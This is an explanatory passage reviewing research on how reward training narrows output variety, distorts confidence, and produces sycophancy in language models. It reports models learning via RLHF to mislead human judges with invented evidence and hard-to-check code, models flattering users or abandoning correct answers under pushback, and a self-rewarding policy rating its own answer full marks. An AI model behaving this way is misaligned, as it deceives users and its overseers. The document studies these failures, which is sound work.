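The language model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random day of the week, according to *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong. When asked to name a city, Gemma-3 gives one of four cities in 75% of its answers. Researchers call this mode collapse. Each answer may be fine on its own, but variety is a property of the distribution of responses, so a developer cannot score it one response at a time, as they can with lists or mentions of goblins. They can instead measure the share of response pairs that match, where a higher share means less variety. For a known distribution, this share is the sum of the squared probabilities.

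Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made one of the first careful comparisons of output variety before and after PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO. For each of 500 posts, they generated 16 summaries with each version. After PPO, the summaries of a given post shared far more of their wording and were much closer in meaning. A third measure of variety, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

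Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike, though the effect was much smaller. Best-of-16 with the same reward model did not make summaries more alike in wording or meaning, so choosing high-scoring summaries was not enough to cause the effect. The researchers also saw no clear loss of variety in models trained to follow general instructions, but they suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers.

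*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) reports a more recent case of sameness across prompts. A policy trained with GRPO was supposed to learn each user's preferences by asking questions, but for one medical task it asked eight users with different preferences the same three questions in the same order.

### Raters' preference for typical text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this tendency in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then computed how probable each response was under an untuned model. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The researchers express this as a reward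 with two parts, leaving noise aside:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is what the response is really worth, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text, or typicality bias. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the untuned model and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-regularized optimum gives

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

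Among equally good responses the last factor is the same, so the optimum raises each old probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to one. This favors whatever was already common. Suppose that a model knows four equally good jokes:

| Exponent | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Chance that two responses match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference model) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
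| 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.1% | 66% |

The effect may be weaker in practice than the formula suggests. The estimates of α come from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the reward depends on the average, then the exponent for a response of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, it is 1.57 for a 10-token joke but only 1.06 for a 100-token answer. Of two equally correct responses, the more probable one may also be better written, and raters would then be right to prefer it.

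A reward built from the model's own confidence can depend entirely on how typical a response is. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied methods that train without known answers in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Some of these methods reward a response for being probable under the policy, and others for matching the most common answer among the samples. He and colleagues conclude that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution. Performance first rose and then fell with every method they tested. Sharpening helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong.

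Much of the lost variety is still in the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five responses, each with a probability, instead of one response. In creative writing, this made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the untuned model's diversity. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap between what models can describe and what they sample. When the prompt called for every option to be equally likely, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, that option's logit was more than 14 above the runner-up's, making it over a million times as likely. Doubling the sampling temperature would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely.

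### Whether the objective itself favors few answers

Variety can shrink even if raters have no preference for typical text. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a narrow policy is often what maximizes the objective. Suppose one good answer scores 0.01 more than another and the reference model finds them equally likely. At the optimum, the better answer is 1.1 times as likely as the other when the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.001, a value they use as an example of a weak penalty.

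When two correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, so a rare answer stays rare relative to a common one at any β. To make a rare answer y as likely as an equally rewarded common answer z, a developer can add β · log(π_ref(z | x) / π_ref(y | x)) to the reward of y. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method based on this adjustment. In their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the method increased variety without lowering quality.

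*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows only that every response with some probability under the reference model keeps some at the optimum, so the policy never becomes completely deterministic. A response with a probability of one in a billion satisfies the proof, but a user would almost never see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing the expected reward and treats the penalty as only working against it. That fits the formula well, since the optimum approaches the reference model as β grows.

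When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, the summaries of a given post became less varied, rather than more varied as the formula would suggest. A real PPO run can end far from the optimum, so the formula is a weak guide to how much variety will remain.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before training against a reward, can cause much of the narrowing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and training with verifiable rewards. Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct in DPO. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO made Think's responses slightly more varied. During training with verifiable rewards, Instruct also lost 37% of the pretrained model's original variety on school mathematics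 problems, as the policy settled on the most common correct strategy. This loss may not harm a user who wants one right answer.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found a similar pattern in fiction. They had models from each training stage of two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then used the other family's pretrained model to measure how surprising each story was per token. Supervised fine-tuning made the stories 9.2% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 24.9% less for Zephyr. After DPO the reductions were 7.0% and 24.0%, so preference training added no further reduction by this measure. However, when measured with each family's own final model, the stories were less surprising after DPO than before it, which suggests that DPO was strengthening a style particular to the family. These results don't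 show whether the stories became more repetitive, since predictable stories can still differ from one another.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also used the models as judges to test whether training had made them favor predictable stories. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, training raised the preference for the more predictable one by less than a percentage point. With only ten prompts, the researchers could not rule out a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Asking which story was "more creative" did not work, because every trained model failed a basic check on that question. One preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself in 87% of pairs. A developer who wants to track creativity with a judge model should run such a check first.

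*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can increase variety in models that are less varied than the data they should match, and reduce it in models that are more varied. "More variety" is therefore a poor target unless the report specifies how much the task calls for.

Comparing the final policy with the pretrained model instead of the reference model would wrongly attribute to the reward any variety lost during supervised fine-tuning. It makes sense to measure variety in all three models.

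### Forecasts and accidental discoveries

The growth of lists and bold type was predictable. Both are common enough in most starting models for a reward to act on, and scoring 200 edited pairs shows whether a reward model favors them. Reflection used prevalence and advantage together to make a usable forecast of this kind for markdown in Beam. The direction of the change in variety is also predictable when the reward favors typical text, or when good answers differ in reward and the penalty is weak. The size of the change is not predictable. Nor is the stage at which most of it will occur, since two lines of models trained in the same three stages lost their variety at different stages.

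The goblins were discovered by chance, through complaints about something else and a researcher who had noticed the word, but the evidence was already in the training logs. For every word, a script can compare the average reward of responses that contain it with the average for other responses to the same prompt, then rank words by the gap multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the word's prevalence. Someone has to read the list, because much of it would be ordinary words that good answers need. Repeating the scan during the run would give a rare word more chances to show up as it spreads. The scan would not have predicted the spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, because the Nerdy reward did not apply there. To catch that, a developer has to test each checkpoint on prompts outside the rewarded condition.

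Some habits may be impossible to forecast from the starting model. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 GRPO runs in which a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model rated its own answers from 0 to 9 and trained on the ratings. The runs were split evenly between two ways of asking for the rating. All of them started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each ended up somewhat different. One policy professed love for the universe, another wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another called its own answer a complete draft worth full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a reward that changes along with the policy is probably less stable than a fixed reward model. Still, a developer who sees a strange habit in one run should check whether it recurs in a second run before looking for its cause in the data.

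## Hedging and expressed confidence

A developer can measure a model's confidence by its hedge words, the number it states when asked how sure it is, and the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. These measures may differ for the same answer. For example, a model may write "The answer is Lyon" without a hedge, state 80% confidence when asked, and give the token "Lyon" a probability of 99%. Reward training affects each measure through a different mechanism, so a change in one is weak evidence about the other two.

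### The probabilities behind the answers

Pretraining encourages calibrated probabilities because its loss is −log p for each actual next token, which a model minimizes by giving 70% probability to a continuation that follows 70% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes research that found pretrained models generally well calibrated and post-trained models much less so. The early evidence came from Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 and from OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

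The formula for the KL-regularized optimum predicts this loss of calibration even when the reward is perfect. Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart and gives answer A 70% probability and answer B 30% on all of them, and A is right on 70% of them and B on the other 30%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its sampled answers are right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, A's average reward is 0.4 higher than B's, so the optimum multiplies A's odds by exp(0.4/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 55, which raises A's probability to 99% and accuracy to nearly 70%. The policy now almost always gives its best guess, but it assigns 99% probability to an answer that is right only 70% of the time.

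Much of the lost information may be recoverable. Lamparth and colleagues note that Kadavath and colleagues could largely repair the miscalibration on multiple-choice questions by changing the sampling temperature. In the example, training makes the log-odds of A almost six times as large, and the formula gives nearly the same factor for a question on which the model started at 60%. Raising the temperature shrinks all log-odds by the same factor, which may be why a single setting works across questions.

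Reward training is also not the only cause of miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that named instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes. As with variety, the drift has to be measured from the reference model, not the pretrained one. A small model may be poorly calibrated even before tuning. Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, found that the token probabilities of an untuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model barely correlated (0.035) with whether its answers to school mathematics problems were correct.

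### How raters and reward models treat doubt

Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that human raters mark down answers that express uncertainty. This is partly reasonable, since a correct answer is more useful when stated plainly than when hedged. The preference becomes a fault when raters score a confident wrong answer above a hedged one.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models share the preference for expressed confidence. They appended a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to better and worse responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Given two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, whether the response was the better or the worse one. When the worse response had the high score and the better response had the low one, the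 reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores. Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so these models probably had no chance to learn how to interpret them.

The reward models of 2026 still penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* tested five, including the RewardBench 2 leader at the time. The researchers compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on questions with known answers. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

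The same researchers had each reward model choose an answer and then a confidence level of "low", "medium" or "high" for it. An ideal reward model would choose "high" for correct answers and "low" for wrong ones. The rank correlation between the chosen confidence and correctness was 0.35 for the best of the five, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.07 for the next three, and about zero for an older model. The better current reward models therefore match confidence to correctness to some extent, but even with a correlation of 0.35, many confident mistakes could earn high scores.

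Some kinds of hedging can become more common. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on political questions and found that weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid commitment) rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) by 4.1%. On a second benchmark, where an assistant describes products, all three rose substantially while the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating passed 80%. A script that counts "some", "may" and "suggests" would show more hedging here, even though the model was not admitting uncertainty more often, so it makes sense to count admissions of ignorance, such as "I don't know", separately from vague qualifiers.

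### From the reward model to the policy

A reward model's preference for confidence changes the policy only if the policy's training responses differ in the confidence they express. Leng and colleagues showed how much this matters by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO twice, using the same reward model. One run used ordinary prompts. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked the model to state its confidence.

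The first figure in each cell below is the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's direct answers. The second is accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest average confidence the model could have had given those two values. It equals the actual average confidence if the model was overconfident at every level of stated confidence.

| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests |
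|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.09, 97% | 0.07, 98% | 0.10, 100% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.21, 93% | 0.17, 94% | 0.22, 100% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.46, 87% | 0.43, 89% | 0.55, 99% |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43, 91% | 0.41, 91% | 0.50, 100% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.86, 98% | 0.88, 99% | 0.90, 100% |
| Object counting | 0.51, 99% | 0.51, 100% | 0.50, 100% |

Ordinary PPO lowered this model's calibration error on four of the six tests, because accuracy improved by more than confidence rose. This differs from Leng and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary PPO harms calibration. When training included requests for confidence, the error rose on five of the six tests. That policy seems to have learned to state near-certainty about everything, and its AUROC was close to 0.5 on every test, so its stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.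 Ordinary PPO changed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model less, raising its calibration error by between 0.002 and 0.014 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K.

This difference helps explain a null result from 2026. Lamparth and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 updates with GRPO against one of the five reward models that *One Bias After Another* had found to penalize hedging. Average stated confidence ended at 80%, one point below its starting level, and ECE and accuracy on trivia questions barely changed. Only the runs with an added length penalty became overconfident. The training prompts were general user requests, and few of the responses would have contained a confidence figure. By the covariance rule, training has little effect on a property, such as stated confidence here, that hardly varies among the sampled responses.

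The result does not rule out a change in tone, because Lamparth and colleagues measured stated probabilities. They mention preliminary evidence from Hosking and colleagues that RLHF makes responses sound more assertive. But Hosking and colleagues compared models that differed in base model and training data, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. The GRPO runs were also short, and they started from a model that its developer had already post-trained and that was already overconfident, so earlier training may have caused most of the overconfidence.

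Cataneo's small study suggests the opposite. On 500 school mathematics problems, the untuned Llama model had an ECE of 0.65 and the instruction-tuned version 0.28. The comparison covers all of post-training, including the supervised stage in which a model first learns to answer questions about itself, so it is weak evidence about the effect of reward training in particular.

In the same study, Cataneo put an external confidence estimate averaging 25% into the prompt. The tuned model reported that figure when told to, but gave 65% on average when asked "How confident are you?" A developer who rewords the question between checkpoints could easily mistake the effect of the wording for drift.

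### Why a right-or-wrong reward ignores doubt

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Under a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, giving that answer earns 0.3 on average, whether the model states it with complete certainty or with a careful warning. Answering "I don't know" earns 0. The reward therefore encourages guessing over abstaining, but neither encourages nor discourages hedging the guess.

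Hedging can decline under this reward even though the checker does not score it. Suppose that half of a model's responses to a question are hedged, and that 30% of the hedged responses and 60% of the rest are correct. At β = 1, the average weight exp(r/β) is 1.52 for hedged responses and 2.03 for the rest, so the share of hedged responses falls from 50% to 43%.

That decline does not necessarily indicate overconfidence. In the same example, accuracy rises from 45% to 69%, so fewer of the policy's answers warrant a hedge, and hedged answers are still more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. Overconfidence means confidence has grown more than accuracy, which a count of hedge words alone cannot show.

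A developer can encourage the model to abstain when it is unsure by penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −k and an abstention earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.4 on average. This reward teaches the policy when to answer, but not how to express its confidence.

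### Paying for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster can maximize, on average, only by reporting the probability it really believes. The Brier score is the most familiar one. If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (q − c)². An answer that is right with probability p has an expected penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

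which is smallest when q = p.

Used alone, this penalty would have a perverse effect. An honest 30% guess has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero has no penalty at all. The reward that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 avoids this by combining correctness with the Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

For the answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

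| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier penalty alone | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.57 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | +0.09 |
| 0% | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

When the policy states its actual chance of being right, p, the combined reward averages p². This increases with p, so the policy always does best on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer receives at most 0, less than the average of 0.09 for an honest guess with a 30% chance of being right.

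*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training for calibration cut a model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The average Brier penalty fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 35.8% confidence for every answer would have a penalty of 0.23, so the trained model must have learned to separate its better answers from its worse ones. It gave low confidence to most of its remaining errors. The researchers suggest that the pretrained model already had the underlying information, and that training improved how the model turned it into a stated confidence.

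A scoring rule can only reinforce confidence levels that the policy states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence remains concentrated in a narrow range throughout training with calibration rewards. If a model always states 90% or 95%, its samples provide no information about the reward for stating 30%. The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence, including low confidence on wrong answers. For those answers, training covers only the confidence figure, so the model does not learn to imitate the reasoning.

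For tasks without an answer key, Leng and colleagues used the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness. Their method removes the stated confidence from a response, scores what remains, and compares that score with a running average. It then raises the reward for high stated confidence if the score is above the average, or for low stated confidence if it is below. On CommonsenseQA, this gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05, compared with 0.17 under ordinary PPO.

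AUROC hardly changed, however, at 0.58 in both cases. The method mainly lowered confidence overall and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The bonus is also proportional to stated confidence, so it is not a proper scoring rule. If a response is likely to score above average, stating 100% confidence maximizes the expected bonus.

Calibration rewards of this kind score only the stated confidence figure, so a policy can write three paragraphs in a completely authoritative tone and add "confidence: 30%" at the end without being penalized for the mismatch.

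### Wrong answers that convince people

A response can also inspire unjustified confidence through its arguments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reward training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and to write programs for competition-style problems. People judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program.

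The reading task used one reward model trained on judgments of such arguments and another trained on general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. The table shows changes in percentage points, along with the error rates before and after training.

| Task and reward | Judges' approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
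|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training barely improved correctness. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when defending wrong answers, and more judges accepted those answers with full confidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that often passed the judges' own tests. In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded correctness itself, and the resulting models misled people far less often.

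Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. The reward models never received the passage. Because the policy had little chance of finding the right answer and the reward models could not identify it, training could improve little except how convincing the arguments were. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

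Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. With the newer model but the original shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the gain. They did not repeat the human judgments or test the task-specific reward model.

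A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long source. They stand by the claim that the deception was unintended.

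As the critics argue, the reading results cannot show what ordinary RLHF does, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. But raters do often approve claims they have not checked, as Wen and colleagues say, so the results are best taken as evidence of what happens when a reward cannot detect errors. The problems with the programming result are less serious. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could itself encourage dense code. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

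### When to expect overconfidence

The most predictable kind of overconfidence is in the answer probabilities. It should appear whenever the reward favors the most likely answer and the KL penalty is weak, even if confidence itself isn't rewarded. This matters to a developer who uses those probabilities to decide, for example, which answers to send to a human. Fitting a new temperature on held-out questions may be enough to correct it.

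Stated confidence should rise when training prompts ask the model to state its confidence and a reward model scores the responses. The clearest case is Leng and colleagues' training run with prompts that requested confidence. Developers can check for this risk before training by adding high and low confidence scores to both right and wrong answers, then scoring each version with the reward model. If the training responses contain no confidence scores, the best guess is that reward training will leave stated confidence roughly where it was, which is already too high for many starting models.

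Plain admissions of doubt will probably become rarer under most current reward models, and somewhat rarer under verifiable rewards if hedged answers are more often wrong. Persuasive errors are most likely where the reward model lacks the source, the tests or the time that a careful person would need to find the mistake. Developers can check for this before training by giving a few knowledgeable people exactly what the reward model will receive and asking whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

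## Flattery and agreement with the user

A policy can also win approval by telling users what they want to hear. It may accept a false claim, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or give unearned praise and endorsement. Researchers measure these behaviors with different tests, and the same reward can make one more common and another less common.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) first labels each user claim with a category such as valid, invalid or contested. It counts a response as inappropriate agreement only if the response fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, so a model would not be marked down for confirming that Paris is the capital of France. The grader, a language model, matched the majority of three human labelers on 92% of 299 responses.

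### Tests for different kinds of sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran four tests on five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta:

| Behavior | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong suggestion | The user adds a tentative wrong answer to a question | Accuracy fell by up to 27% |
| Repeating a mistake | The user names the wrong poet and asks for an analysis of the poem | Models often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the real poet |
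| Giving way | The user doubts a correct answer and asks "Are you sure?" | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Biased feedback | The user says they like, dislike or wrote a text, then asks for comments | Comments were more positive on texts the user liked or wrote, and more negative on texts the user disliked |

These tests can miss approval of the user's conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user but still flatters them.

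Information about the user can also make a model more likely to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph user profile before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Developers whose product gives the model a memory of each user should therefore test checkpoints both with and without that memory.

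### What raters prefer

Sharma and colleagues used 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to test whether human raters reward agreement. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated the effect of each feature on the rater's choice, with the others held constant. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

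Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether raters chose a response, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses. The analysis did not separate cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that separation in three datasets. They scored each response from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The table shows how often the more validating response was preferred minus how often the less validating one was, in percentage points. Community Alignment is a dataset of choices by people in five countries, built to study differences in values.

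| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters often prefer validation when the user is right, so much of that preference is deserved. The clearest exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters strongly favored responses that validated users' moral claims when those claims were invalid. Raters also preferred validation more strongly when the user had shown little openness to disagreement.

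If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model trained on it may learn to reward agreement itself, even with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out this risk, but they did not train reward models on the three datasets to measure it.

Raters may also choose a sycophantic response because they cannot tell that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that agreed with the misconception and one that explained why it was false. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeing response to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing response to a correction with a full explanation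 45% of the time.

The comparison favored agreement because the researchers had selected each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 samples. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about ordinary responses. They are more relevant to a policy under strong reward pressure, which may learn to write agreeing responses that are just as persuasive.

### When rater bias reaches the reward

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a bias among raters makes the learned reward favor agreement. They consider pairs in which one response endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing response. The bias statistic is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

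B = E[log(P / (1 − P))]

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly and there is unlimited data, B equals the average reward of responses that agree with the user minus the average reward of responses that correct the user. By the covariance rule, if this difference is positive, training with a strong enough KL penalty makes agreement more common.

B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the ordinary responses and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so B, the weighted average, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward then favors correction on average, so counting how often raters prefer agreement can give the wrong direction.

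Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward still favors agreement if

B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the formula's average error in predicting P, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B has to exceed 0.22. Agreement would reach that level by winning every comparison with a probability of about 55.5%, so even a mild bias can be enough if it is consistent.

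This bias favors whatever the user believes, so balancing the opinions in the data would not remove it. A reward model trained on equal numbers of users from both sides of a political question can still learn to reward agreement with each of them.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters may prefer responses that agree with the user. Raters may choose the more supportive response without sharing the user's belief, or they may share the belief and think the agreeing response is correct. Shared beliefs should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they then judge the answers using the same misconceptions they brought to the prompts. The researchers conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic rewards and policies than ratings by independent people, but they have not tested this.

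The evidence from the three datasets is indirect and mixed. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, which is consistent with their strong preference for validating invalid moral claims. But the overall preference for validation was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the user. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses. A proper test would have prompt writers and independent raters judge the same pairs of responses.

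### Measuring the reward gap

A developer who already has a reward model can measure the gap directly. Shapira and colleagues used prompts from Sharma and colleagues' tests in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. They scored all 128 with three open reward models and compared the two groups' average scores. The reward models had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

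The reward models scored agreement with the user higher than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across reward models and question sources, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, sycophantic responses became more common on prompts where the reward favored agreement and rarer on prompts where it favored correction. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of drift, because the gap was calculated from another model's responses.

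A PPO-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the original across the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because the researchers used an existing open model, which they had not trained against the reward models they measured.

Some of the gap between the two groups of responses could come from differences other than agreement. An instruction to support the user can make a response warmer, more assertive or longer, and the researchers did not control for length or for how positive the wording was. A few prompts also contain no real error. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

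A developer can reduce the first problem by having a language model write agreeing and correcting responses of similar length and tone. It also makes sense to measure the gap separately for suggested answers, challenges, and requests for feedback, since a reward model may favor correcting facts but still favor praising a weak essay.

### Sycophancy during training

Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy in two experiments with Claude 2, a commercial model. In the first, they sampled up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. This made the model less likely to accept users' wrong suggestions and to repeat the wrong poet's name when a user misattributed a poem. In the second, they tracked Claude 2 itself during reinforcement learning. As training went on, however, the model repeated the wrong name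 more often and gave more biased feedback.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N thus changed sycophancy in opposite directions, even with the same reward model. A best-of-N test can therefore predict the wrong direction for a particular training run. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning is inherently worse than best-of-N. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed to it.

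The reward model could detect sycophancy better than its ordinary scores suggested. When Sharma and colleagues put an explicit request for truthful answers before each conversation, the responses it scored highest were less sycophantic. In another experiment, they instructed a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. When the reward model chose the best response without the added request, about 75% of its choices were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%, so truthful responses were often available but did not score highest.

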